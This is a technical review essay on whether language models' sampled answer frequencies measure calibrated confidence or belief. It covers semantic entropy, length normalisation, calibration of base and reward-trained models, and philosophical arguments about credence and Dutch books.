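Pishehvar and colleagues divide entropy by the logarithm of the sample count, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, to compare results from different numbers of samples. When every question has ten samples, the division only changes the units. But the result depends on the sample count even when the answer shares stay the same. Ten samples split 6, 3 and 1 give 0.39. A hundred samples split 60, 30 and 10 have the same entropy, but the logarithm of the sample count is twice as large, so the result is half that and the distribution looks less uncertain only because the analyst took more samples.

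All five rules describe the whole set of answers rather than any one of them. Lin and colleagues call such a measure uncertainty and reserve "confidence" for a score given to a particular response. In the first split, the entropy is 0.90 whether the user received A or C, but A's share is 0.6 and C's is 0.1. Lin and colleagues found that confidence was a more reliable guide than uncertainty to whether a given response was correct.

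Lin and colleagues also propose a rule for answers that partly overlap, such as "Olympia" and "Greece" when the question is which place had Zeus as its patron god. The judge gives each pair of responses a similarity between 0 and 1, and a formula converts the similarities into an effective number of meanings. For two responses with similarity *a*, that number is 2/(1 + *a*), if each response counts as fully similar to itself. Two identical responses count as one meaning, two unrelated ones as two, and two with a similarity of 0.5 as 1.33. Herbold and Lemmerich regard this kind of rule as a softer version of grouping and recommend it for tasks such as essay writing, where answers don't fall into clear categories. The result still summarises the sampled responses, but it depends more on the judge.

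### Adjusting for length

Some scores replace the answer distribution with a different quantity. The most common example is length normalisation, which uses the average probability per token instead of the probability of the whole response. Engineers use it because long responses have low probabilities even when the model is fairly sure of each word. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has an overall probability of about 0.00004.

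Suppose one answer is a single token with a probability of 0.6, and another has three tokens with probabilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. The second answer's probability is the product of these three, 0.32, so a sampler would produce the first answer nearly twice as often. Length normalisation takes the geometric mean, the product raised to the power 1/*n* for *n* tokens. This gives 0.69 for the second answer and leaves the first at 0.60, which reverses their order. The two scores add up to 1.29, so they can't be the probabilities of two competing answers.

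Length normalisation raises the probability of an *n*-token response to the power 1/*n*, which is what a temperature of *n* would do to whole responses before rescaling. It therefore treats a one-token response as if the temperature were 1 and a three-token response as if it were 3. More samples won't correct this, because the adjustment remains even when the analyst knows every probability exactly. If the concern is that a long answer has many possible wordings, the remedy consistent with the answer distribution is to add up their probabilities.

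The replacement can still be useful. Pishehvar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a length-averaged token score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. In detecting a small Gemma model's mistakes, entropy had an AUROC of 0.871 and the token score had 0.647. But the token score could catch some of the consistent errors that entropy misses, because the tokens of a repeated wrong answer may still have low probabilities.

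## What training makes the distribution represent

An analyst can get a good estimate of a model's answer distribution by sampling at temperature 1 without truncation, taking enough draws and grouping the responses well, but still not know what the probabilities represent. A probability of 0.6 for an answer could reflect how often people write it, how often it is correct or how much reward it received during training, and these can differ for the same answer.

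### Three probabilities for one coin

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) illustrates the problem with a biased coin. To put numbers on their example, suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but people who write about coin tosses mention heads 80% of the time. A model that has learned to imitate such text will give "heads" a probability of 0.8 after "The coin landed on".

Suppose a user asks the model to predict the next toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. An ideal predictor says "heads" with probability 1, because that answer is right 60% of the time. A model that said "heads" only 60% of the time would be right just 52% of the time.

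The coin's probability of landing heads is 0.6, not 0.8 or 1. Wagner and Abend argue that to get this figure, the user has to ask for the probability, so that the model states it in the response instead of expressing it through how often it gives each response. They call this second-order prediction, as distinct from distribution estimation (imitating the text) and response prediction (giving the single best answer).

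The wording of a prompt alone can change the task. After "The keys to the cabinet", a text model should give "are" a probability that matches how often it comes next in similar sentences. If a user quotes the same words and asks which word is most likely to follow, and "are" is the most common continuation, the correct reply is "are" every time. Wagner and Abend point out that researchers have compared these two probabilities and treated the gap as a fault in the model.

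The same reasoning applies to repeated sampling. If a model's best guess at someone's date of birth has a 60% chance of being right, the model will be right most often if it gives that guess every time. Ten samples would then all agree, and an analyst who reads agreement as confidence would report 100% confidence. Studies usually call this overconfidence, but Wagner and Abend call it a "category error", because a distribution over best responses is not meant to match the chance of being right.

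A model can show no dispersion and still be answering as well as it can. But this argument is about ideal training, and only experiments can show whether the answer distributions of real models match their accuracy. For base models, they match surprisingly well.

### Why a base model's answers might be calibrated

A base model's training loss depends on individual tokens, not on whether an answer is true, so it is not obvious that training would produce calibrated answers. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation. Suppose that, across all the questions where a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every response that gives the top answer, whatever its wording, by 0.64 and rescaling so the total is 1 lowers the answer's probability to 0.6. This reduces the average loss on these questions by about 0.02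 nats.

In symbols, the adjustment changes the probability of a response *s* to

$$p'(s) \propto p(s)\,e^{\tau}$$

if *s* gives the top answer, and leaves other responses unchanged before the rescaling. The number *τ* depends only on how probable the top answer was. Here it is −0.44. Making the adjustment requires no new facts about any question, so a well-trained model shouldn't have left such an easy gain unclaimed.

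This is difficult because a network sets the probabilities of tokens, not whole answers. In the earlier example about the capital of France, the model started its response with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It" (0.3) or "Rome" (0.2), and the answer Paris had a total probability of 0.74. To lower that total to 0.60 in the same way, the network must change "Paris" to 0.405, "It" to 0.287 and "Rome" to 0.308, and lower "Paris" after "It is" from 0.8 to 0.678. The right change for "It" depends on the 80% chance that a response starting with "It" will give the answer Paris. The network can therefore make the adjustment only if it can estimate, before writing the answer, which answer the response is likely to give.

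Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a base model will be calibrated on a set of questions if it could easily learn to predict its own answer distribution from the question alone. The model doesn't need to know which answer is correct. Their argument has three steps, only one of which has a full proof.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated on its top answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss | Full proof |
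| Training on text leaves no easily learned adjustment that would lower the loss | Assumption, with a proof of a weaker result about small models inside slightly larger ones |
| The adjustments are easy to learn if the model can easily predict its own answers | Proof that a small circuit can compute them from the running probabilities, but not that training would find it |

The first step also assumes that the model is tested for calibration on the same kind of questions it was trained on. Developers train base models on a vast mixture of text, not only on trivia, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that such a model behaves as if it had been trained on each test set. They expect this assumption to fail for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the text that follows such questions is often wrong. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA,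 but they listed the possible answers in the prompt and had the model answer with a letter.

### Tests on base and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematical datasets, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Five worked examples in each prompt showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, after step-by-step reasoning.

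For each question, they drew 50 responses at temperature 1 and grouped them by answer. They took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence and checked whether that answer was correct.

Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. In the multiple-choice results of Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, calibration improved with size. They had also doubted that a model could be calibrated without seeing the options, because different wordings of one answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", would split its probability. Adding up the probabilities of the different wordings solves this problem.

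Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. These models differ from base models in many ways, so a comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models is more informative. The first was the base model Mistral-7B. The second was the same model after fine-tuning on example answers, which uses the log loss, as training on text does. The third had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the responses that people or other models preferred. The third model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This result fits the theory, which covers only models trained with the log loss, but it comes from a single model family.

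Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on mathematics, though often in the opposite direction. Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder set.

Voting explains part of this. Suppose each chain of reasoning reaches the right answer 60% of the time, and the wrong answers are scattered. The right answer will win the vote on almost every question, yet its share will be only about 0.6. That share is accurate as the chance that the next chain will be right, but too low as a measure of confidence in the winning answer. Wagner and Abend make the same point about human judges. If the judges' mistakes are independent, their majority verdict is more reliable than the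 size of the majority suggests.

According to the theory, training doesn't correct the mismatch because a model that reasons in writing often can't predict its final answer before it starts, so it can't make the adjustment at the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this with adapters, the small sets of added weights described earlier, on 15 combinations of five Qwen2.5 base models and three response styles on GSM8K. Where the adapter came close to the true distribution, the original model was well calibrated. The gaps were large in the combinations with step-by-step reasoning and in the one where the smallest model answered in sentences. Because nearly all the bad cases involved reasoning, the test can't show whether the difficulty of prediction caused the miscalibration or only accompanied it.

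### What a base model's 0.6 refers to

These results complicate Wagner and Abend's account, in which a prompt with worked examples makes a model choose the best response. That should concentrate the model's distribution on one answer, but the base models had five worked examples in every prompt and still spread their probability across answers in line with how often those answers were correct.

A likely reason is that the words after a trivia question in ordinary text usually come from someone who knew the answer, such as the writer of a quiz book. Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of questions whose printed answers are A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. A model that has learned these proportions is estimating a distribution of text, but because the printed answers are nearly always true, the proportions also give the chance that each answer is right. Wagner and Abend allow for this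 case, since they accept that text probabilities match the world where writers faithfully report what they have observed.

The match fails when writers leave out the obvious or repeat a mistake. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models favour green as the colour of bananas, presumably because people rarely bother to mention that a banana is yellow. They also cite a survey in which about 10% of American adults said that the Earth is flat. A model that reproduced those opinions would confidently tell about one user in ten that the Earth is flat. More samples would give a better estimate of that percentage, but it would still describe people's opinions.

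Baldelli and colleagues write that neither training on text nor later training gives a model an incentive to produce calibrated probabilities. They mean probabilities that match a distribution a user requests, so the claim doesn't contradict the results for base models. A user who asks for a random city, for example, wants a spread of cities rather than one right answer. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuning on numerical distributions also made models more varied on requests of this kind, and increased the number of first tokens that shared most of the probability by a factor of ten to a hundred. A model can therefore be bad at choosing cities at random even if its probabilities on trivia questions match how often its answers are correct.

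### What a reward does to calibrated probabilities

Reward training pursues a different goal, usually with the penalty mentioned earlier for moving away from the starting model. If *p*₀ is the starting distribution, *r* the reward and *β* the strength of the penalty, the trainer looks for the distribution *p* with the highest value of

$$\sum_s p(s)\,r(s) \;-\; \beta \sum_s p(s)\ln\frac{p(s)}{p_0(s)}$$

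The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from *p* to *p*₀. The whole expression can also be written as

$$\beta \ln Z - \beta \sum_s p(s)\ln\frac{p(s)}{p^*(s)}, \qquad p^*(s)=\frac{p_0(s)\,e^{r(s)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities *p*\* add up to 1. Only the remaining sum depends on *p*. It is another Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is never negative and equals 0 only when *p* is the same as *p*\*. The best distribution is therefore the old one with each probability multiplied by exp(*r*/*β*) and then rescaled.

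Suppose the model starts out perfectly calibrated on questions like the one with answers A, B and C, so the answers' probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are also their chances of being right. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model can't distinguish the questions where A is right from the others, so the average reward is 0.6 for giving A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. With *β* = 0.2, the multipliers are *e*³, *e*^1.5 and *e*^0.5, or about 20.1, 4.5 and 1.6. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01.

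| Penalty strength *β* | A | B | C | Chance that a sampled answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.001 | Below 0.001 | 0.60 |

The model gives more right answers as the penalty weakens, but A is still right on only 60% of the questions. At *β* = 0.2, unmodified sampling would recover the 0.89, but a user who read that number as the chance of being right would be badly misled.

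This has the same mathematical form as the adjustment in the theory of calibration, but the exponent depends on different quantities. In the calibration adjustment, *τ* depended on the gap between confidence and accuracy, and it would be 0 for a calibrated model. The reward exponent is *r*/*β*, which differs between answers even if the model starts out perfectly calibrated.

No temperature exactly reverses the change. Restoring the original ratio of 2 to 1 between A and B takes a temperature of about 3.2, while restoring the ratio of 3 to 1 between B and C takes about 1.9. For any two answers *i* and *j* with different starting probabilities, the required temperature is

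$$T = 1 + \frac{r_i - r_j}{\beta \ln\left(p_0(i)/p_0(j)\right)}$$

One temperature would work for every pair only if differences in reward were proportional to differences in the logarithm of the starting probability.

An approximate repair can still be quite good. At a temperature of 2.5, the probabilities 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01 become 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11, which are close to their values before reward training. For questions with two answers, the temperature that exactly restores the original probabilities under this *β* ranges from about 3.5, when the answers start out almost tied, to 2.1, when one starts at 0.99. A single temperature within that range would be somewhat wrong on most questions and badly wrong on few, which may be why one temperature largely repaired the reward-trained models that Kadavath and colleagues tested.

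The repair works less well if the analyst has only samples. For example, a model might start with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99 on its top answers to two questions, each with two possible answers. Before reward training, ten samples include both answers 65% of the time for the first question and 10% of the time for the second. After training with *β* = 0.2, the top answers have probabilities of 0.998 and 0.9999, and ten samples include both answers about 2% and less than 0.1% of the time. The logits still show which question the model is less certain about, but ten samples almost never do.

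Rewards based on people's preferences can do more damage, because they may favour an answer that is less likely to be right. If raters liked B's style enough to give it an average reward of 0.8, and the other rewards stayed the same, B would end up with a probability of 0.57 and A with 0.42, and no change in temperature could reverse that order.

The derivation describes an ideal endpoint, and real training may stop well short of it. It also assumes that the model cannot tell the questions apart. When the model has memorised a training question, the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, so the model becomes nearly certain with good reason.

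*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes miscalibration to what developers choose to measure. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. The paper treats the resulting overconfidence as damage that developers would avoid if they measured calibration. Wagner and Abend regard the same concentration of probability as appropriate for a system whose job is to give the best answer. They agree with the paper about the cause but disagree about whether the answer distribution should serve as a measure of confidence.

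### How far recent models have moved

Much recent work on reasoning models is about the confidence the models state in their answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models trained with correctness rewards are systematically overconfident, and that developers have to train for calibration separately. Fewer studies compare the spread of sampled answers before and after such training.

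*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) followed an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model through training with correctness rewards, testing it on competition mathematics with eight samples per problem. As the derivation predicts, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The model was very confident even when it was wrong, and its confidence differed little from one prediction to another.

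Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, measured sampled answers directly and found much less change. They trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, rewarding only correct answers, and tested them on that set and three others. The table gives the expected calibration error, averaged over the four sets. The last column shows the results for a different reward, which they designed.

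| Model | Before reward training | After a correctness reward | After Yu and colleagues' reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |

Yu and colleagues say that a correctness reward degrades calibration, but in their results the average calibration error barely changed. Llama's average combines a fall on HotpotQA, from 0.295 to 0.257, with rises on the other three datasets. Accuracy rose from 19% to 31% on HotpotQA and hardly changed on the others. The starting models were already far from calibrated on some datasets, and at least the Llama model seems to have been instruction-tuned, so earlier training may already have done much of the damage to calibration.

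Their formula for confidence also affects the figures. They raise *e* to the power of minus the semantic entropy, which for A, B and C gives 0.41 rather than 0.6, the share of the most common answer. A model whose top answers were right exactly as often as their probabilities implied would therefore look underconfident. Because the formula's result never exceeds the share of the most common answer, any overconfidence it shows would be at least as large if that share were used instead.

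Results from different papers are hard to compare for similar reasons. *BaseCal* reports a calibration error of 0.244 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model. Yu and colleagues report 0.077 on the same question set for what appears to be the same model before they trained it. *BaseCal* drew its samples at temperature 0.5, which exaggerates agreement among them, but the studies also differ in other ways, so temperature may not explain the whole gap.

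*BaseCal* also found that post-trained models in the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo2 families were all worse calibrated on TriviaQA than their base models. Olmo2's developers released a version after each stage of training, and every stage made calibration worse, including fine-tuning on example answers. That seems to conflict with the Mistral comparison, where the model fine-tuned only on examples stayed better calibrated. But *BaseCal* measured confidence by the average probability of the tokens in a response, and that average can be high because a model has learned a standard phrasing, even if it hasn't become more certain of the answer.

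Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, tested the commercial models ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral on three sets of difficult questions. They corrected a bias that makes models look overconfident. If an analyst picks the most common answer and then reports its share of the same samples, that share is too high on average, because the answer came first partly by luck. When two answers each have a true probability of 0.5, the winner's share averages 0.62 in ten draws and 0.56 in fifty.

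They correct this by choosing the answer from one batch of samples and measuring its share in another, which gives 0.5 on average for the tied question. The corrected share can be too low on hard questions, because the answer chosen from the first batch may not be the model's most likely one. For most combinations of model and question set, the corrected share was still better calibrated than the confidence the model stated in words.

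This result counts against Wagner and Abend's advice in practice, but not against their argument. They concede that models often state poorly calibrated probabilities, but argue that a better model would state better ones, whereas a better response predictor would put even more of its probability on one answer.

### Training the spread itself

A correctness reward gives nothing for a wrong answer, whether or not the model's wrong answers agree. A model can therefore learn to repeat one mistake as consistently as it would a right answer. Yu and colleagues designed a reward to discourage this. The trainer samples several responses to a question and rewards the correct ones. It also rewards each right response for agreeing with the other responses and each wrong response for disagreeing with them.

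The extra reward for a right response is the share of the other responses that give the same answer, and for a wrong response it is the share that give a different answer. Suppose five of eight responses are wrong and all name the same city. Each of the five differs from three of the other seven responses, so it gets 3/7, or 0.43. If the five had named five different cities, each would have gotten 1. On a question the model always gets wrong, the extra reward is highest when every response is different, which does not make any of them right. Yu and colleagues therefore keep the correctness reward and increase the weight of the extra reward as training goes on.

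The method reduced the average calibration error for all three models and also raised the AUROC, from 0.788 to 0.868 for Qwen. Nobody adjusted the confidence values afterwards, so an analyst who samples such a model at temperature 1 still measures the model's own distribution as faithfully as before. But the wrong answers vary partly because training rewarded variety among answers that the labels showed to be wrong. The spread works as a learned warning signal, much as a stated "I'm not sure" would.

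The same experiments included models trained to state their confidence in words. One training method, Rewarding Doubt, gave an average calibration error of 0.133 for Mistral and 0.122 for Qwen, close to the results for trained spread, but 0.197 for Llama. Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA also fell from 68% to 55%.

A probability that the model states in its output also depends on the sampler. Yu and colleagues found that a Llama model trained by another method to report its confidence gave substantial probability to more than one confidence value, even when the answer was held fixed. The number also varied between responses that worded the same answer differently. Someone who wants the model's stated probability for A must therefore choose between taking the most likely number and averaging several samples.

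## Whether the distribution read out is a degree of belief

Treating the 0.6 for A as a credence requires a rule for mapping text to propositions and a reason to think the model has beliefs for the rule to measure.

### A formula for credence

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a rule that relies on agreement. The analyst asks the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and adds up the probabilities of all the responses that assent to *p*, which gives *as*(*p*). The responses that dissent give *ds*(*p*). The model's credence in *p* is then

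$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Suppose we ask a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and it answers "Yes" with probability 0.55, "Indeed" with 0.05, "No" with 0.15 and "Probably" with 0.15, and declines to answer with 0.10. The assent probability is 0.60 and the dissent probability is 0.15, so the credence is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. Hofweber and colleagues leave out refusals because a model may decline a question for reasons unrelated to what it believes. For practical work they suggest using only "Yes" and "No", which here gives 0.79.

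Assent can also be a whole sentence, such as "I couldn't agree more", so no single pass of the network yields the exact figure. An analyst can estimate it by sampling many responses to the question, discarding those that neither assent nor dissent, and taking the share of the rest that assent. The A, B and C example also used repeated sampling, but there the model answered one open question, whereas the formula needs a separate yes-or-no question for each answer.

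The probabilities in an answer distribution add up to 1 for any model, because each response counts towards one answer, so their sum is no evidence of coherent beliefs. Credences from separate questions don't have to add up to 1. A model might assent to A, B and C with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, although only one of them can be right. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately don't require a model's credences in *p* and not-*p* to add up to 1, because a definition of credence has to cover irrational believers too.

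### Why a base model might have no beliefs

The formula gives a number for any language model, but Hofweber and colleagues think that base models generally have no beliefs for it to measure. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a network's internal states represent the world, but representing something is not the same as believing it. A false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas someone who isn't head chef at a French restaurant can imagine being one without making a mistake.

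The internal states of a base model have a different function: to help predict text. If a simple but inaccurate picture of the world predicted the training text better than an accurate one, a base model that had learned the inaccurate picture would be working as it should. So by this standard, the picture isn't a belief.

If raters reward truthful responses, later training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truth, and those states can become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting a model to a camera might have the same effect, as might training on text chosen because it is true, but not training on text that merely happens to be true. They concede that raters can reward only what the raters think is true, and they leave open how closely a state must be connected to truth to count as a belief.

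In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that because a model was trained to predict tokens, it can do nothing else. Hofweber and colleagues mostly avoid this fallacy, since their argument is about what counts as an error in a base model, not what the model can do. But their argument oddly implies that if two networks had identical weights, one from training on text and the other from rewards for truth, only the one rewarded for truth would have beliefs, although both would give the same answers to every question.

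Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue in *How LLMs Might Think* that if language models think at all, they probably do so only by association, in a way that standards of rationality don't apply to. Hofweber and colleagues limit the claim that these standards don't apply to base models, and exclude models fine-tuned for truthfulness from it.

Their position also attributes beliefs to post-trained models, which tend to be worse calibrated than base models. Experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues showed that many base models give an answer about as often as that answer is right, while post-trained models are often overconfident. This doesn't contradict the position, because a barometer can be accurate without believing anything and an overconfident person still has beliefs.

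The finding does cause trouble for another part of the argument. Hofweber and colleagues hold that a model that aims at truth ought to have coherent credences, meaning credences that obey the rules of probability. They rely on a 1998 result by the philosopher James Joyce, which they explain with the Brier score, summed over propositions rather than averaged. A model with a credence of 0.6 in both *p* and not-*p* scores 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether *p* is true or false. Credences of 0.5 in both score 0.50, so they are closer to the truth in either case. Joyce proved that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are closer to the truth whatever the facts.

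The argument assumes that the goal is to have credences close to the truth, but a reward for correct answers sets a different goal. If the right answer is "yes" for 60% of a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, giving "yes" a probability of 0.6 minimizes the average squared error. Always answering "yes" maximizes the average reward. Reward training can therefore give a model's states the function of producing true answers without giving its answer probabilities the function of showing how likely those answers are to be true.

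### Which words count as agreement

Keeling and Street reach the same formula from the other direction and reject it. They consider three candidates for a "bridge principle", a rule linking token probabilities to credences in propositions. The table shows each one applied to the *Fight Club* example.

| Principle | How it defines the credence | Credence | Why Keeling and Street reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
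| Simple | Probability of "Yes" | 0.55 | "Sure" and "absolutely" express the same answer |
| Additive | Total for "Yes" and its equivalents | 0.60 | Some probability goes to irrelevant tokens, so the totals for and against don't add up to 1 |
| Normalised | Total for "Yes" and its equivalents, divided by the total for "Yes", "No" and their equivalents | 0.80 | It ignores "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" |

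The normalised principle is essentially the formula of Hofweber and colleagues, who include whole sentences as well as single tokens. The reason for counting "yes" and "no" but not "triangle" is that only the first two express an attitude to the proposition. But "probably" expresses one too, so by the same reasoning the analyst must also count it.

Counting a "probably" answer means combining the probability that the model says "probably" with the degree of confidence the word expresses. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to do this. In the example, treating "probably" as full assent gives a credence of 0.83, while treating it as half assent and half dissent gives 0.75.

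Hofweber and colleagues anticipate the problem and exclude all such phrases, including "I am quite sure that *p*", because people should say they are certain only if their credence is high. If a model's expressions of certainty helped determine its credence, nobody could use the credence to check whether those expressions were appropriate. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that *p*" as two statements, *p* and a comment on the speaker's state of mind, and counting only *p* as an assent.

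This is a better reason for the exclusion than the one Keeling and Street attack, but it doesn't help with a model that hedges most of the time. Suppose the model answers "Probably" with probability 0.90, "Yes" with 0.099 and "No" with 0.001. The formula gives a credence of 0.99 based on a tenth of the responses, although the other nine tenths express something weaker. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that the model is at fault because its hedges don't match its credence. But the hedges might equally be the better evidence of what the model believes, and the formula rules that out by definition.

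They also limit the formula to what they call revealed belief, because it would fail for a model that had learned to lie. This limit matters because many researchers want to test whether a model is honest about its confidence. Such a test has to compare the model's answers with its beliefs, but the formula derives the beliefs from the answers.

### The same question in other words

Another objection from Keeling and Street applies to all three principles. Models give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", although the two questions mean the same thing. Hofweber and colleagues use "Is it the case that *p*?" in their formula, but they don't show why that wording should have priority.

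An analyst could sample answers to many wordings of a question and pool them. Keeling and Street mention this approach, but say it would need its own explanation of why the pooled answers should reveal a credence. The result also depends on which wordings the analyst includes. If three wordings give 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85, the average is 0.70, but adding two more that give 0.55 lowers it to 0.64.

Anyone who offers bets at these inconsistent probabilities can lose money. Suppose a model gives 0.60 under one wording and 0.70 under the other, and a trader can buy and sell at those prices. The trader buys a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if Fincher directed the film, sells the same ticket for 70 cents under the other wording, and keeps 10 cents whoever directed it. A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) includes a test of this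 kind, which it calls extensionality. If a model's probabilities attach to descriptions and not to the events they describe, the rules of probability do not apply to them.

### Betting odds as a measure of belief

The idea of measuring beliefs by bets is much older than language models. In *Truth and Probability* (1926), Frank Ramsey called the method fundamentally sound but inexact, because people value an extra pound less when they already have many, some people like or dislike betting for its own sake, and the offer of a bet may change the opinion it is meant to measure. Bruno de Finetti supplied the central theorem in the 1930s, restated in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026): a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

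Andrews and Sarkar used the theorem to test 15 models without knowing any right answers. They gave each model 60 days of returns for a stock and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of various returns on the next day. In one especially bad case, a model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to one or the other happening. The last figure should have been the sum of the first two, 0.7833. With these probabilities as prices, someone who bought a third of a unit of a bet on each separate event and sold a third of a unit of a bet on the combined event would make 0.011 whatever the stock did.

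The guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from about 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of nearly 100. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold.

Andrews and Sarkar warn that they measure the coherence of responses, which may not correspond to beliefs. Random sampling also affects their result because they set the temperature to 1 where they could, so a model can state different probabilities for the same event in different sessions. Even if the model's average probabilities were coherent, three probabilities from separate draws would rarely add up.

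It is unclear whether an incoherent language model is irrational. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational, from a toaster, to which standards of rationality don't apply. A language model is hard to classify because it learned from text that contradicts itself, so its contradictions may be failures of reasoning or the result of learning that text well. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) compares this problem to the one social scientists face when a practice in another culture seems strange, and recommends their pragmatic methods for deciding when to call behaviour irrational.

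Keeling and Street connect betting to a wider dispute about what credences are. Behaviourists, including many economists, treat credences as formal constructs derived from choices. If a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, they can be described as maximising expected utility with one particular set of credences. Mentalists hold that credences are real mental states that help cause behaviour. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models must mean the mentalist kind, because they cite answer frequencies, rather than consistent choices, as evidence.

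The behaviourist reading requires preferences that satisfy the axioms, and language models may not have them. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which Tak and colleagues tested language models on a closely related set, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and found widespread violations, though far fewer when the models reasoned at greater length.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), object to defining credence by bets or preferences. They imagine a Zen monk who has opinions about how likely things are but no preferences, so no bet attracts him. If such a monk is possible, credence can't be defined as betting behaviour, though betting behaviour can still be evidence of it. Similarly, how often a model gives an answer across samples might indicate its credence in that answer, but this needs an argument, and defining credence as that frequency doesn't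 supply one.

### From credences to answer frequencies

Keeling and Street accept that sampling at temperature 1 without truncation avoids distortion, but they still find no account of why a model's credences, if it has any, should show up in how often it gives each answer. For people, they suggest a rough account in which having a credence disposes someone to report a figure close to it. That account doesn't cover how often a person gives an answer. Someone who is 60% sure that Fincher directed *Fight Club* will probably say "yes" every time they are asked for a plain answer, rather than six times out of ten.

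Recent evidence suggests that capable models behave similarly. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single hidden number can account for a model's responses to many prompts. They used 500 cases in each of three settings, where the model had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case they used 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out. They inferred the hidden number from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others.

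For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. They remained accurate for types of decision, and even for settings, that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit their statistical model. Allowing two hidden numbers did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable. They also required higher probabilities when a decision took the form of a bet, which might reflect the aversion to betting that Ramsey described. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

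This is better evidence for something like credence than Keeling and Street had in 2024, when they judged the case inconclusive. But the hidden number is not the share of sampled answers. Smolin and Wilder set its scale by the probabilities that models stated, and collected only one response to each prompt. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})} = a + b\,\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

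where *z* is the hidden number and *a* and *b* vary with the model and the prompt. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, a model with *z* = 0.6 says "yes" 60% of the time. If *b* is 10, it says "yes" 98% of the time. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models come closer to applying a threshold, which corresponds to a large *b*.

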